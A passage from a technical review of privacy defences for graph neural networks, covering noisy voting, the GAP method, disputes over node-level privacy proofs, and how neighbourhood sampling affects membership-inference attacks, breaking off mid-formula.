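Noise does less damage when one record can affect only a small part of the answer. Private prediction achieves this by training several models on separate parts of the data and releasing a noisy vote. In a well-known version called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), each model votes for one class, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of votes for class $i$ on query $x$. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) gives the released label as

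$$\arg\max_i\left\{n_i(x) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\right\}.$$

One training record affects one model, which can move its vote from one class to another. The sensitivity is again √2, so σ is again 13.7, but the vote counts can run into the hundreds. If 200 of 250 models vote for one class and 50 for another, noise of this size practically never changes the winner. For 100 queries, σ rises to 137, and the noise changes the winner 22% of the time.

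Papernot, Song and colleagues refined the method in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018). They found that a query causes the least privacy loss when the models agree, which is also when the label is most likely to be right. One variant answers only if the noisy count of the winning class passes a threshold, so the operator uses the privacy budget on the queries with the most reliable answers.

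Adding noise to the votes can also expose the vote counts. Without noise, a repeated query always returns the same winning class, which hides the margin. Once noise is added, an attacker who can repeat the query can estimate the counts from how often each class wins. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that this attack becomes easier as the noise grows. The attack does not break the privacy guarantee, which covers the training records and not the votes.

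In theory, private prediction can need far fewer examples than training a private model. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) describes a learning problem that needs a finite number of examples for private prediction but infinitely many for private training. In practice, private training has mostly done better. Van der Maaten and Hannun tested linear models on handwritten digits and found that noise on the logits "performs poorly across the board", even with the proven bound on sensitivity. Voting among 256 models did better. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the best method up to about 80 queries, beyond which a private training method was more accurate. With δ = 0.00001, private training was at least as good for any number of queries.

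On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the crossover came after about five queries, beyond which DP-SGD did better. This training method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Its privacy loss does not depend on the number of queries, because every prediction is computed from weights that are already private. Even at ε = 5, however, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one, which classified 86.6% of images correctly. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspect that crude accounting of the privacy loss from each query puts voting at a disadvantage, so better accounting might narrow the gap with DP-SGD.

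Voting works less well on graphs because splitting the nodes into parts cuts the edges between those parts. Olatunji and co-authors adapted PATE to GNNs, but Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, consider it generally impractical because it needs a lot of unlabelled public data.

### Private weights and exposed neighbours

Private training is enough for an image classifier because a prediction depends only on the weights and the submitted image, but a GNN also uses the graph at every query. Even if an operator trains a GNN with perfect privacy and keeps the graph secret, deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ still changes the posterior of $v$. The posterior therefore contains information about the edge that no amount of noise during training can remove. *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) takes this problem as the starting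 point of its design.

One node also affects many answers, because in a two-layer GNN that sums neighbours' features, a node can change the posterior of every node within two hops. If there are 100 such nodes, including itself, and each posterior can move by √2, the sensitivity of the full set of answers is $\sqrt{200}$, and σ is again 137. Popular nodes in a social network have far more than 100 others within two hops.

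A privacy guarantee for a graph must state what counts as one record. Edge-level privacy hides the presence of one edge, while node-level privacy hides a node with its features, label and all its edges, and is much harder to achieve. Edge-level privacy is suitable only if the node data are public or harmless, and it does not address membership inference, which tries to determine whether a node was in the training data. A vendor could truthfully advertise either as "differential privacy". The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

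### GAP: noise inside the aggregation

GAP puts the noise where the graph enters the computation. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, trained on features and labels without any edges, turns each node's features into a short vector (16 numbers in the experiments). GAP scales every vector to length 1.
2. For each hop, GAP sums the vectors of a node's neighbours, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum and scales the result back to length 1. The next hop starts from these noisy vectors.
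3. A classifier learns to predict labels from the stored vectors and never reads the edges again.

Because every vector has length 1, removing one edge changes one sum by a distance of at most 1. With $K$ hops, Sajadmanesh and colleagues proved edge-level privacy with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

For two hops, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁷, this gives σ ≈ 2.1. Across 16 entries, the noise vector has a typical length of about 8.5. This is much longer than one neighbour's contribution, which has length 1, but the sum over 60 similar neighbours is several times longer than the noise, so GAP works best on dense graphs.

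The formula contains neither the number of training steps nor the number of queries, because GAP computes the noisy sums once and uses them for both training and prediction. Further queries therefore add no privacy loss, which solves the composition problem as long as the graph stays the same. When new edges arrive, the operator must recompute the sums from both old and new edges, and the privacy loss accumulates. *PriDyG* (2026) treats this as an open problem for earlier private GNNs and reports that they still lose substantial accuracy at practical privacy budgets.

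For node-level privacy, GAP also trains the encoder and classifier with a private method and keeps at most $D$ randomly chosen neighbours per node, with $D$ between 100 and 400. Sajadmanesh and colleagues compared GAP with a network that ignores edges and with a GraphSAGE model that had private weights and extra noise in its aggregation at query time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Model | Guarantee | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
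|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | none | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| GAP | edge, ε = 4 | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| Network without edges | edge, ε = 0 | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| GAP | node, ε = 8 | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Private network without edges | node, ε = 8 | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |
| Private GraphSAGE, noise at query time | node, ε = 8 | 37.2% | 60.5% | 27.5% |

Edge-level privacy is possible on these graphs with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The last row matters most to an operator who hopes to add calibrated noise to an existing GNN, because on all three graphs its accuracy is lower than that of a model that ignores the edges. GAP avoids this only because its classifier is trained on noisy sums, so using it means training a new model, not protecting an existing one.

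Sajadmanesh and colleagues also ran the shadow-model attack of Olatunji and colleagues. Against GAP without noise, the attack's AUROC was 0.82 on Facebook and 0.67 on Amazon. With node-level noise at ε = 16, it fell to 0.53 and 0.52. A budget of 16 gives almost no formal guarantee, so stopping this attack evidently takes far less noise than a meaningful guarantee would. The guarantee at ε = 16 is too weak to show whether the same noise would stop a stronger attack.

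### The dispute over GAP's node-level guarantee

The node-level figures depend on a proof that Xiang and colleagues reject. The proof counts a node's effect on its neighbours' sums but omits the node's own sum, where replacing the node can change every term. They calculate that if each node has at most $D$ neighbours, the noise is too small by a factor of $2(D+1)$, or 202 for $D = 100$.

They also argue that no correction could rescue the approach. Node-level privacy requires a node's released vector to look much the same whatever the node is, while a classifier needs the vectors of different nodes to differ. For $C$ classes, and a classifier that predicts a class as often as it occurs, they prove that precision on that class is at most

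$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta(C-1)}{C - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With ten classes and ε = 2, the ceiling is 45%.

*Differentially Private Decoupled Graph Convolutions for Multigranular Topology Protection* (Chien, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this ceiling by using a weaker privacy definition, Graph Differential Privacy. This definition protects every node except the one whose label the user requests, on the grounds that people who query their own predictions already have their own data. The paper re-proves GAP's guarantee under it, but the privacy budget is four times as large for the same noise, and keeping the original budget takes twice the noise. The budget grows because the definition allows a node to be replaced, not just removed, and a new vector can point the opposite way and change a neighbour's sum by 2.

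The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on who can query the model. If users can query only their own nodes, the guarantee of Chien and colleagues is the relevant one. In the standard membership attack, however, the attacker queries the node whose membership is in question, and Chien and colleagues' definition does not cover that node.

Xiang and colleagues protect training nodes at query time without adding noise. They train with a private method and then let each test node aggregate only from other test nodes, so no training node's data is read at query time. This allows unlimited queries, but the edges between test nodes remain exposed. At ε = 2, their GCN reached 77.5% accuracy on a ten-class Amazon graph. They too had to revise their privacy proof after finding a bug in an earlier version, which suggests that these proofs are hard to get right on graphs.

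### Why attack success does not measure ε

Since differential privacy limits every attack, a successful attack ought to reveal something about ε. Rearranging the limit on the true positive rate gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

An attack that flags 60% of members and 25% of non-members would imply ε is at least 0.88. Auditors of ordinary models use this reasoning to check whether a claimed privacy budget can be true. It assumes that members and non-members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a member with a non-member leaves the joint probability of the data unchanged, so any difference the attacker exploits must come from training.

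Khosla proved that this assumption can fail for GNNs in the inductive setting. In the theorem, a data point consists of a node's features and label, plus its $L$-hop neighbourhood and the features of the nodes in it. The training graph contains only edges between training nodes, so each member's neighbourhood depends on which other nodes are members.

Three papers joined in a line, a–b–c, are enough to show the problem. If the training nodes are a and b, the data point for b lists a as its neighbour. Swapping a and c makes b and c the training nodes, but the data point for b still lists a, which is no longer in the training graph, when it should list c. The swapped collection of data points therefore cannot occur, while the original can, so their probabilities differ.

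This happens even when the operator picks training nodes uniformly at random. Snowball sampling, which starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours, creates another problem because it reaches well-connected nodes more often. Suppose an attacker guesses that nodes with many edges are members, and so labels 60% of members correctly and 25% of non-members incorrectly. The formula would again give ε ≥ 0.88, even if the model returned the same posterior to every query and had an ε of zero. The attacker learned about membership from how the operator chose the training nodes, and noise in the model or its answers cannot hide that.

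A high attack score on an inductive GNN therefore does not refute a claimed privacy budget, and Yıldırım and Khosla propose a Bayesian definition of membership privacy partly for this reason. The theorem does not give the size of the error in a particular experiment. It also does not affect the common case in which the full graph is available and fixed during training and the operator chooses the labelled nodes at random, because exchangeability then holds. The GAP experiments meet these conditions, so a strong attack there would have been valid evidence against the claimed ε.

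Auditors can also avoid comparing real members with non-members. Xiang and colleagues gave their auditor access to every noisy gradient during training and let it plant artificial ones. The measured ε came close to the theoretical value at ε = 2 and never exceeded it. Such an audit needs the operator's cooperation, since an outsider who sees only posteriors cannot run it.

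## Perturbing the neighbourhood of the queried node

An operator can also alter what the model reads, leaving the answer as the model computes it. Olatunji and colleagues call their version of this the neighbourhood sampling defence (NSD). It adds no numerical noise. All the randomness comes from the choice of neighbours. For each query, the operator

1. receives the node $v$ and its $L$-hop neighbourhood;
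2. picks $k$ of $v$'s direct neighbours at random and discards the others;
3. leaves the neighbourhoods of the $k$ chosen neighbours intact;
4. runs the unchanged model on what remains and releases the posterior.

Olatunji and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 0 to 3. At $k = 0$, the model reads only the node's own features.

In a two-layer model, discarding a direct neighbour also cuts off every node that $v$ can reach only through that neighbour. Suppose $v$ has eight neighbours, and each has seven further neighbours that it shares with none of the others. The full 2-hop neighbourhood then contains 64 nodes besides $v$, and keeping only $k = 2$ direct neighbours leaves 16. NSD removes less in a graph with many triangles, because the chosen neighbours keep their own neighbourhoods intact. If a discarded neighbour has an edge to a chosen one, its features still reach $v$ in two steps.

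The released posterior is an output of the model itself, so its entries are never negative and always sum to one. A user who receives a single answer therefore cannot tell from its form that the operator has interfered. Raw Laplace noise, by contrast, often produces invalid probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a model averages over a node's eight neighbours. On some feature, six neighbours have the value +1 and two have −1, so the full mean is 0.5. Sampling $k = 2$ neighbours gives 28 equally likely pairs. Of these, 15 (54%) contain two +1s and give the model a mean of 1, 12 (43%) are mixed and give 0, and one (4%) contains two −1s and gives −1.

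Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is $1 + 2m$, where $m$ is the neighbour mean and the 1 comes from the node's own features. With all eight neighbours, the first class has a posterior probability of 0.88. With two sampled neighbours, the probability is 0.95, 0.73 or 0.27, depending on which two are drawn. Only the last value changes the predicted class, and it occurs in 4% of queries. The sampled mean is correct on average, but the posterior probability averages 0.83 instead of 0.88 because the softmax is not linear.

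In general, if the feature has standard deviation ω among the $d$ neighbours, the sampled mean varies around the full mean with variance

$$\frac{\omega^2}{k}\cdot\frac{d-k}{d-1}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.87 for $k = 1$, 0.57 for $k = 2$ and 0.42 for $k = 3$. The formula gives zero when $k = d$, because the operator then discards nothing, and when ω is zero, because all the neighbours are then alike and it does not matter which ones the operator keeps.

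In a GCN, sampling also shifts weight towards the queried node. GCNs usually count a node as one of its own neighbours, so a node with eight neighbours has a degree of 9 and gives its own features a weight of 1/9. If the software recomputes the degree after sampling, sampling $k = 2$ neighbours raises that weight to 1/3. If each neighbour also has a degree of 9, the node's own features then make up 46% of the total weight instead of 11%. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own vector separate from the neighbour average, so it avoids this shift.

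### Why fewer neighbours might hide membership

Olatunji and colleagues based NSD on their finding that the attack tends to predict the same membership status for a node and its neighbours, because their posteriors are similar. Computing $v$'s posterior from a few randomly chosen neighbours makes it less similar to theirs. This argument is not quite complete, because the attack classifier takes one posterior at a time as input, so a loss of similarity cannot directly cause an error. The posterior also has to move to a value that the classifier associates with the wrong membership status.

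A better reason may be that training fits the model to each member together with a particular set of neighbours. If a query reproduces that set, the model tends to give the confident answer it learned, and discarding neighbours can make the set differ from the one seen in training.

NSD might also disrupt a signal that the standard attack ignores. A member takes part in the training of its neighbours as well as its own, so its presence should affect how well the model fits them. Lassila and colleagues proved that the best possible attack on node $v$ uses this. Besides the loss on $v$, it needs the quantity

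$$\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_L(v)} m_u\left(\ell_u^{\text{with } v} - \ell_u^{\text{without } v}\right),$$

where $m_u$ is 1 if node $u$ is a member and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_u$ is the model's loss on $u$ when the graph does or does not contain $v$. The attacker compares the result with the same quantity in shadow models. Under NSD, a query about a direct neighbour $u$ with $d_u$ neighbours keeps $v$ among them with probability only $k/d_u$, which is 25% for $k = 2$ and eight neighbours. In most of the other queries, the answer for $u$ contains nothing about $v$.

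NSD does not provide a useful privacy guarantee. It never alters the queried node's own features, which are what a membership attack targets. It protects edges slightly more. With mean aggregation, an edge between $v$ and one of its $d$ neighbours enters the computation with probability $k/d$, which gives a differential privacy guarantee for one query with ε = 0 and δ = $k/d$. For $k = 3$ and 492 neighbours, δ is 0.006, about 600 times the 0.00001 used in the noise calculations above. For $k = 2$ and eight neighbours, δ is 0.25.

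### Sparse and dense graphs

If a node has $k$ or fewer neighbours, NSD discards nothing and the user receives the ordinary posterior. A user who supplies the neighbourhood can arrange this by submitting no more than $k$ neighbours. How often it happens otherwise depends on the graph. In the 2021 experiments, Cora nodes averaged 3.9 neighbours when the attacker had the whole graph and 1.1 when the training graph was separate from the rest. An average of 1.1 means that at most 28% of nodes can have four or more neighbours, so at $k = 3$ the defence leaves at least 72% of answers unchanged. The Reddit averages were 492 and 70. At $k = 3$, NSD discards more than 99% of the neighbours of a Reddit node that has 492.

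Density matters partly because of the share of neighbours lost, but also because of how precise the answer was before sampling. The share lost can't be the whole explanation, because the variance formula hardly depends on $d$ once $d$ is much larger than $k$. If neighbours behave like independent draws, an average over $d$ of them has a standard deviation of $\omega/\sqrt{d}$, and sampling raises this to $\omega/\sqrt{k}$. At $k = 3$, the standard deviation grows by 15% for a node with four neighbours and by a factor of about 13 for a node with 492. As with output noise, the attacker's difficulty depends on how large the added variation is compared with the existing variation. On a dense graph, full averages differ so little from node to node that a small systematic difference between members and non-members can stand out, and sampling can hide it.

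The same arithmetic suggests that NSD gives the least protection to the most vulnerable nodes, because it leaves the answers for nodes with the fewest neighbours unchanged. In their study of node membership, He and colleagues sorted nodes by degree and measured the attack's success on each group. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, an attack that queried with the node's features alone had an AUROC of 0.85 on the quarter of nodes with the fewest neighbours and 0.78 on the quarter with the most. They suggest that aggregating over many neighbours during training dilutes a node's own contribution.

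The attack's success also depends on how closely a node resembles its neighbours. On CiteSeer, the AUROC of the attack with 2-hop queries was 0.66 for nodes whose features were least similar to their neighbours' and 0.83 for those whose features were most similar. For the most similar nodes, ω is small, and replacing one set of neighbours with another barely changes the model's output.

### Withholding edges from a trained model

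Khosla did not test NSD, but her experiments in 2026 are the closest thing to a controlled test of the idea behind it. She kept each trained model fixed and queried it with three versions of the graph:

- the original split, which has the edges within the training set and those within the test set, but none between the two;
- the full graph;
- no edges at all, which for the queried node is the same as NSD with $k = 0$.

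Khosla did this for GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on Cora, PubMed and Chameleon. Chameleon is a network of Wikipedia articles grouped into classes by monthly traffic. On average, 25% of an article's neighbours share its class, compared with 83% on Cora and 79% on PubMed. She trained the models on 10% or 50% of the nodes, chosen either at random or by snowball sampling, which adds at most three neighbours of each node reached.

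In these experiments, removing all edges strongly shifted the GCN's outputs for only 36.2% of Cora nodes after snowball sampling and 29.2% after random sampling.

Khosla gave the attacker more information than the shadow-model attack does. She trained the attack classifier on the target model's own outputs for nodes of known membership, and gave it the loss on each node as well as the posterior. The table shows results for target models trained on a random half of the nodes, with an attacker who knew the membership of half of all nodes and had to infer the rest.

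| Graph and model | Test accuracy, full graph | Test accuracy, no edges | Advantage, original split | Advantage, full graph | Advantage, no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 87% | 68% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 84% | 69% | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cora, GAT | 84% | 69% | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Chameleon, GCN | 59% | 39% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Chameleon, GraphSAGE | 53% | 41% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
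| Chameleon, GAT | 50% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| PubMed, GCN | 88% | 86% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 89% | 87% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| PubMed, GAT | 87% | 86% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The attack did best on the original split, where each member is queried with exactly the neighbours it had in training. This supports the idea that a mismatch between training and query neighbours protects members. The full graph creates such a mismatch by adding neighbours that the model never saw in training, and for GCN and GAT it protected members better than removing all edges did. The full graph also gave the highest accuracy. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 79% on the original split and 87% on the full graph.

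Compared with querying on the full graph, discarding every neighbour of a Cora node lowers the GCN's accuracy by 19 points and raises the attacker's advantage from 0.10 to 0.27, which is a problem for NSD.

The likely reason is that many training nodes had few neighbours or none. In the random 10% samples of Cora, the average node had 0.32 neighbours, so at least 68% of the training nodes were isolated. For an isolated node, a query without edges reproduces the training input exactly. The GCN indeed classified its training nodes more accurately without edges (99%) than with the full graph (96%), but it classified test nodes much less accurately without edges (62% against 80%). The attacker's advantage was 0.73 without edges and 0.33 with the full graph.

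NSD with a small positive $k$ could have a milder version of the same problem. If a member had one direct neighbour in training and has four in the full graph, then with $k = 1$ a quarter of queries will use only the neighbour it trained with. Khosla did not test partial removal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Snowball sampling produces better-connected training graphs on Cora, and the net effect there is the opposite. With half the nodes in training, removing all edges lowered the advantage from 0.34 to 0.30 for GCN, from 0.45 to 0.33 for GraphSAGE and from 0.38 to 0.25 for GAT, but accuracy still fell by 14 to 19 points.

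The most favourable case for removing edges is on PubMed. For a GCN trained on a snowball sample of half the nodes, the attacker's advantage was 0.19 on the original split and 0.32 on the full graph, so here the extra edges helped the attacker. Without edges, the advantage was 0.06 and the model's accuracy was 85% instead of 87%. PubMed's node features evidently suffice for most predictions without the graph. Khosla does not explain why the full graph leaks more in this case. One possibility is that snowball sampling leaves members and non-members in different parts of the graph, so a node's full neighbourhood helps reveal which part it is in.

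Changing the edges often affected GraphSAGE less than the GCN. With a random 10% of Cora in training, the attack's advantage against GraphSAGE was 0.78 on the original split, 0.69 on the full graph and 0.66 without edges, compared with 0.86, 0.33 and 0.73 against the GCN. Khosla suggests that GraphSAGE preserves information about a node whatever its neighbours are, because it treats the node's own features separately. If so, NSD should protect GraphSAGE less. On PubMed, again an exception, the advantage against GraphSAGE with a snowball sample of half the nodes fell from 0.44 on the original split to 0.09 on the full graph.

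He and colleagues' results are also evidence against discarding all neighbours. Their attack was more accurate with the node's features alone than with its 2-hop subgraph in all twelve combinations of model and dataset they tried. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, its accuracy was 75.4% with features alone and 67.1% with the subgraph.

Olatunji and colleagues, by contrast, found that NSD protected better the smaller $k$ was. The results probably differ because the attack classifiers were trained differently. He and colleagues trained theirs on posteriors that the shadow model had computed without neighbours, so it had learned what such posteriors look like for members and non-members. Olatunji and colleagues wanted a defence that the attacker would not notice, and their classifier presumably learned from posteriors computed with full neighbourhoods. Such a classifier can fail on posteriors computed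 from sampled neighbours because they differ from its training data, even if they contain just as much information about membership.

### Sampling and adding edges during training

An operator who is willing to train a new model can start perturbing neighbourhoods during training. GraphSAGE already does this, but to limit computation rather than to protect privacy. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced its neighbour sampling in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* because one node with many neighbours can otherwise bring a large part of the graph into a single prediction. Their two-layer models use 10 random direct neighbours and 25 random neighbours of each of those for every prediction, both during training and afterwards.

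On a dense graph, a small random sample of neighbours can be enough for an accurate prediction, at least if the model was trained on such samples. On Reddit, where a post has 492 neighbours on average, GraphSAGE with mean aggregation used sampled neighbours to identify the right community for 95% of test posts, compared with 58.5% for a classifier that used only the features. NSD also relies on sampled neighbours, but the model it is applied to may have been trained on complete neighbourhoods.

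GraphSAGE's sampling also affects nodes with few neighbours. If a node has fewer neighbours than the sample size, Hamilton and colleagues draw with replacement, so some neighbours count several times and others may not count at all. For a node with two neighbours, with values +1 and −1, the mean of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.32. NSD with $k = 2$ would leave that node's answer unchanged.

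This variation is a defect if accuracy is the only concern. *Advancing GraphSAGE with A Data-Driven Node Sampling* (2019) attributes lower accuracy to the high variance of uniform sampling and trains a second model to pick the most useful neighbours. An operator who used this method would presumably lose some of the randomness that makes sampling interesting as a defence.

The evidence suggests that sampling protects GraphSAGE but does not prove it. Smaller training samples weakened the 2021 attack, and Olatunji and colleagues also credit sampling for GraphSAGE's resistance on dense graphs, where each training pass uses only a small part of a node's neighbourhood. Khosla's version of GraphSAGE uses every neighbour it is given, without sampling. In her experiments with random training sets of half the nodes, it was the most exposed of the three architectures on all three datasets when the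 full graph was available. This is consistent with the protection coming from sampling rather than the rest of the architecture. But the two studies used different attacks and mostly different graphs, and nobody compared the same GraphSAGE model with and without sampling under the same attack.

He and colleagues instead added random edges to the training graph before training GraphSAGE. They reasoned from the results on degree that a node with more neighbours contributes less to its own representation, so the model should memorise less about it. They tested the defence against their strongest attack, which uses the model's outputs for both the node's features alone and its 2-hop subgraph.

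Lowering the attack's accuracy took a great many random edges. On CiteSeer, adding 20 times as many edges as the training graph already had lowered it from 80.1% to 66.0%. The target model trained on a random quarter of the nodes, so its graph had only about 300 edges among 830 nodes, and the defence added roughly 6,000, or 14 unrelated neighbours for each node. On the social network Lastfm, the same proportion of added edges lowered the attack's accuracy from 68.7% to 58.4% and the target model's from 81.9% to 73.3%. The attacker trained the shadow model on a graph without added edges, so an attacker who added edges to that graph too might do better.

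## The two defences measured side by side

Output noise and neighbourhood sampling can't be matched setting by setting, because an operator can add any amount of noise, while NSD has only a few settings, and no rule converts a noise scale into a value of $k$. Olatunji and colleagues therefore matched the defences by how much they degraded the outputs users receive. They ran each defence at each of its settings, recorded the label loss and the confidence distortion, and compared the attack's success at label losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

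The comparison covers plain Laplace noise, with an independent draw for each class; LBP, in which classes in the same group share a draw; and NSD. The target model was always a GCN trained on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Flickr or Reddit. None of the results concern Gaussian noise.

### Attack scores at zero label loss

The table gives the attack's AUROC at zero label loss for the sparse graph Cora and the dense graph Reddit. The average number of neighbours is lower when the training graph is separate from the rest and higher when the attacker has the whole graph.

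| Graph | Classes | Average neighbours | Plain Laplace noise | LBP | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1.1 or 3.9 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Reddit | 41 | 70 or 492 | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.500 |

NSD does best on both graphs, though its lead on Cora is modest. On Reddit it reduces the attack to random guessing, while both kinds of noise leave the AUROC above 0.8. Node degree is the obvious reason for the difference. At $k = 3$, a Cora node with four neighbours loses one of them, while a Reddit node with 70 loses 67.

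Zero label loss is also a hard condition for noise to meet. If two classes are separated by a gap $m$, plain Laplace noise of scale $b$ changes the predicted class with probability

$$P(\text{class changes}) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-m/b}\left(1 + \frac{m}{2b}\right).$$

The smallest scale that Olatunji and colleagues tried for LBP was 0.1. Plain noise of that scale has a 0.5% chance of changing a label when the gap is 0.6, and a 6% chance when the gap is 0.3. Presumably, then, either the zero in the comparison is rounded or the models were confident about nearly every node. Either way, the noise defences were running at or near their weakest setting. The comparison is fair for a user who needs every label intact, but it shows little about how noise performs when an operator can accept losing a few.

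LBP improves on plain noise by 0.063 on Cora, which has 7 classes, but by only 0.016 on Reddit, which has 41. This is surprising because sharing draws should help most when there are many classes. One possible reason is that LBP with two bins draws only two random numbers, however many classes there are. This leaves 39 independent differences between probabilities unchanged on Reddit, compared with five on Cora, and the attack classifier may be able to use them.

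Label loss also depends on what the model predicted before the defence was applied. The GCN targets classified only 29% of Reddit test nodes and 18% to 20% of Flickr test nodes correctly. A defence with zero label loss on the 2021 Reddit model therefore preserves mostly wrong answers, and that result may not carry over to a model accurate enough to deploy.

### Scores that no single attack could produce

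The scores behind NSD's success on the denser graphs are impossible, by the usual definitions, in an experiment with equal numbers of members and non-members, which is how Olatunji and colleagues describe theirs. Under NSD, the attack had a recall of 0.500 on both Flickr and Reddit, with a precision of 0.302 on Flickr and 0.176 on Reddit. With 100 members and 100 non-members, a recall of 0.5 means that the attack finds 50 members. Even if it also flags all 100 non-members, its precision is 50/150, or 0.333, which is higher than either reported figure.

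This is probably because both scores are averages of the values for members and non-members. An attack that calls every node a member has a recall of 1 for members and 0 for non-members, which averages to 0.5. Its precision is 0.5 for members and, by convention, 0 for non-members, which averages to 0.25. An attack that calls every node a non-member gets the same averages.

Results without any defence support this reading. Against a GAT trained on PubMed, the attack had average precision of 0.35 and average recall of 0.52 in one of the two settings. Precision varied much more across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.03 for recall. Class-averaged precision and recall show this pattern when the attack makes the same prediction for every node in some runs and works slightly in others.

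An attack that gives every node the same label would only roughly match the scores. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision would be exactly 0.25, but the reported values lie on either side of that. A precision of 0.176 would require the class that the attack always picks to make up about 35% of the nodes. Alternatively, if the evaluation had included many more non-members than members, an attack that flipped a coin for each node would have a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to the share of members. That would match the scores if members made up 30% of the Flickr nodes and 18% of the Reddit nodes, but it contradicts the stated design.

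Under both explanations, the attack fails, but the posteriors may still carry information about membership. Olatunji and colleagues do not report retraining the attack classifier on posteriors computed with sampled neighbours. If they did not retrain it, it would be unsurprising for the classifier to label every node the same way when given unfamiliar posteriors. This is an inference from the scores, and only repeating the experiment with a retrained classifier could settle it.

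### How the label survives when the neighbours go

The zero label loss is itself puzzling, because a GCN's output can depend heavily on its edges. Removing all edges, which is equivalent to $k = 0$, lowered the accuracy of Khosla's Cora GCN by 19 points. Each prediction that goes from correct to wrong is a changed label, so the label loss in that case must have been at least 0.19. A label loss near zero on Cora therefore almost certainly comes from a larger $k$, at which most nodes keep most of their neighbours.

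On Reddit, even $k = 3$ discards nearly all direct neighbours, so the label's stability must come partly from the chosen neighbours' own neighbourhoods. Three neighbours with 492 neighbours each still give the model up to about 1,500 nodes to draw on, and the second layer receives each of the three as an average that hardly depends on any one node. Also, if most of a post's neighbours belong to the same community, any three of them will usually indicate the same class.

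The GCN's weights provide a second explanation, and this one also accounts for the failure of the attack. (What follows is again a derivation and not a measurement.) Suppose a node has $d$ neighbours, each with $d$ neighbours of its own, and the software recomputes the queried node's degree after sampling. Counting the node as its own neighbour, the weights in one layer add up to

$$\frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{k}{\sqrt{(k+1)(d+1)}}.$$

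The sum is 1 when all neighbours are present ($k = d$), but only 0.32 when $k = 3$ and $d = 492$. Most of the queried node's neighbours are gone, and the remaining ones have small weights because their own degrees are still high. The loss compounds in the second layer because the node's own vector has already shrunk in the first.

Shrinking every logit by the same factor keeps the predicted class and flattens the posterior, much as a high temperature does. The table shows the effect for $k = 3$ in the simplest case, where all nodes have identical features and the model has no bias terms. The initial posterior puts 0.90 on one class and splits the rest evenly among the others.

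| Neighbours per node | Classes | Logits after sampling, as share of original | Top probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (like Cora) | 7 | 92% | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| 10 (like Flickr) | 7 | 65% | 0.90 → 0.69 |
| 70 (like Reddit, separate training graph) | 41 | 29% | 0.90 → 0.12 |
| 492 (like Reddit, whole graph) | 41 | 15% | 0.90 → 0.06 |

No label changes in any row. But a classifier that has learned to associate high confidence with membership would classify almost every node in the last two rows as a non-member. The pattern also matches the role of degree in the 2021 results, with a mild effect on Cora and a drastic one on Reddit.

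The derivation does not fully explain the AUROC of 0.500. If all posteriors flatten in the same way, the order of nodes by confidence stays the same, and an attack that only ranks nodes should keep most of its AUROC. An AUROC of 0.500 means the ranking was lost as well. The random choice of neighbours could have scrambled it, or the classifier could have returned nearly the same score for all these unfamiliar inputs. An attacker could try to undo the flattening by training on posteriors produced with the same sampling.

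The flattening should also be specific to GCNs and the closely related SGC, because GAT's attention weights always add up to one, as do the weights in GraphSAGE's averaging. The 2021 comparison of defences used only GCNs as targets, so its results on dense graphs may not carry over to GAT or GraphSAGE.

### What confidence distortion adds

Olatunji and colleagues plotted the attack's precision against both confidence distortion and label loss, and the derivation shows why both are necessary. With 492 neighbours, the label loss is zero but the distortion is 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. With four neighbours, the distortion is below 0.05. A user who sends cases with a probability under 0.5 to a human reviewer would now be sending every case from the dense-graph model.

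Distortion is harder to interpret for the noise defences, because the Jensen–Shannon distance is not defined for vectors with the negative entries that raw Laplace noise often produces. Measuring it requires clipping or otherwise repairing the noisy vector first, and the choice of repair affects the result. Average distortion is also a poor predictor of whether a user would notice the noise, since a single negative probability is enough to reveal it.

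### A leakage parameter with a prior

The 2021 scores describe how one attack performs on average over many nodes. Yıldırım and Khosla instead estimate how certain an attacker can become about any single node. Their measure, Bayesian membership privacy, starts from the attacker's prior, which is the probability that the operator's sampling method would include node $i$ in the training graph. After observing an output $w$, the attacker updates that probability. The one-sided version, which is concerned only with exposing members, requires

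$$\frac{\Pr(i \text{ is a member} \mid w)}{\Pr(i \text{ is not a member} \mid w)} \le e^{\varepsilon_R}$$

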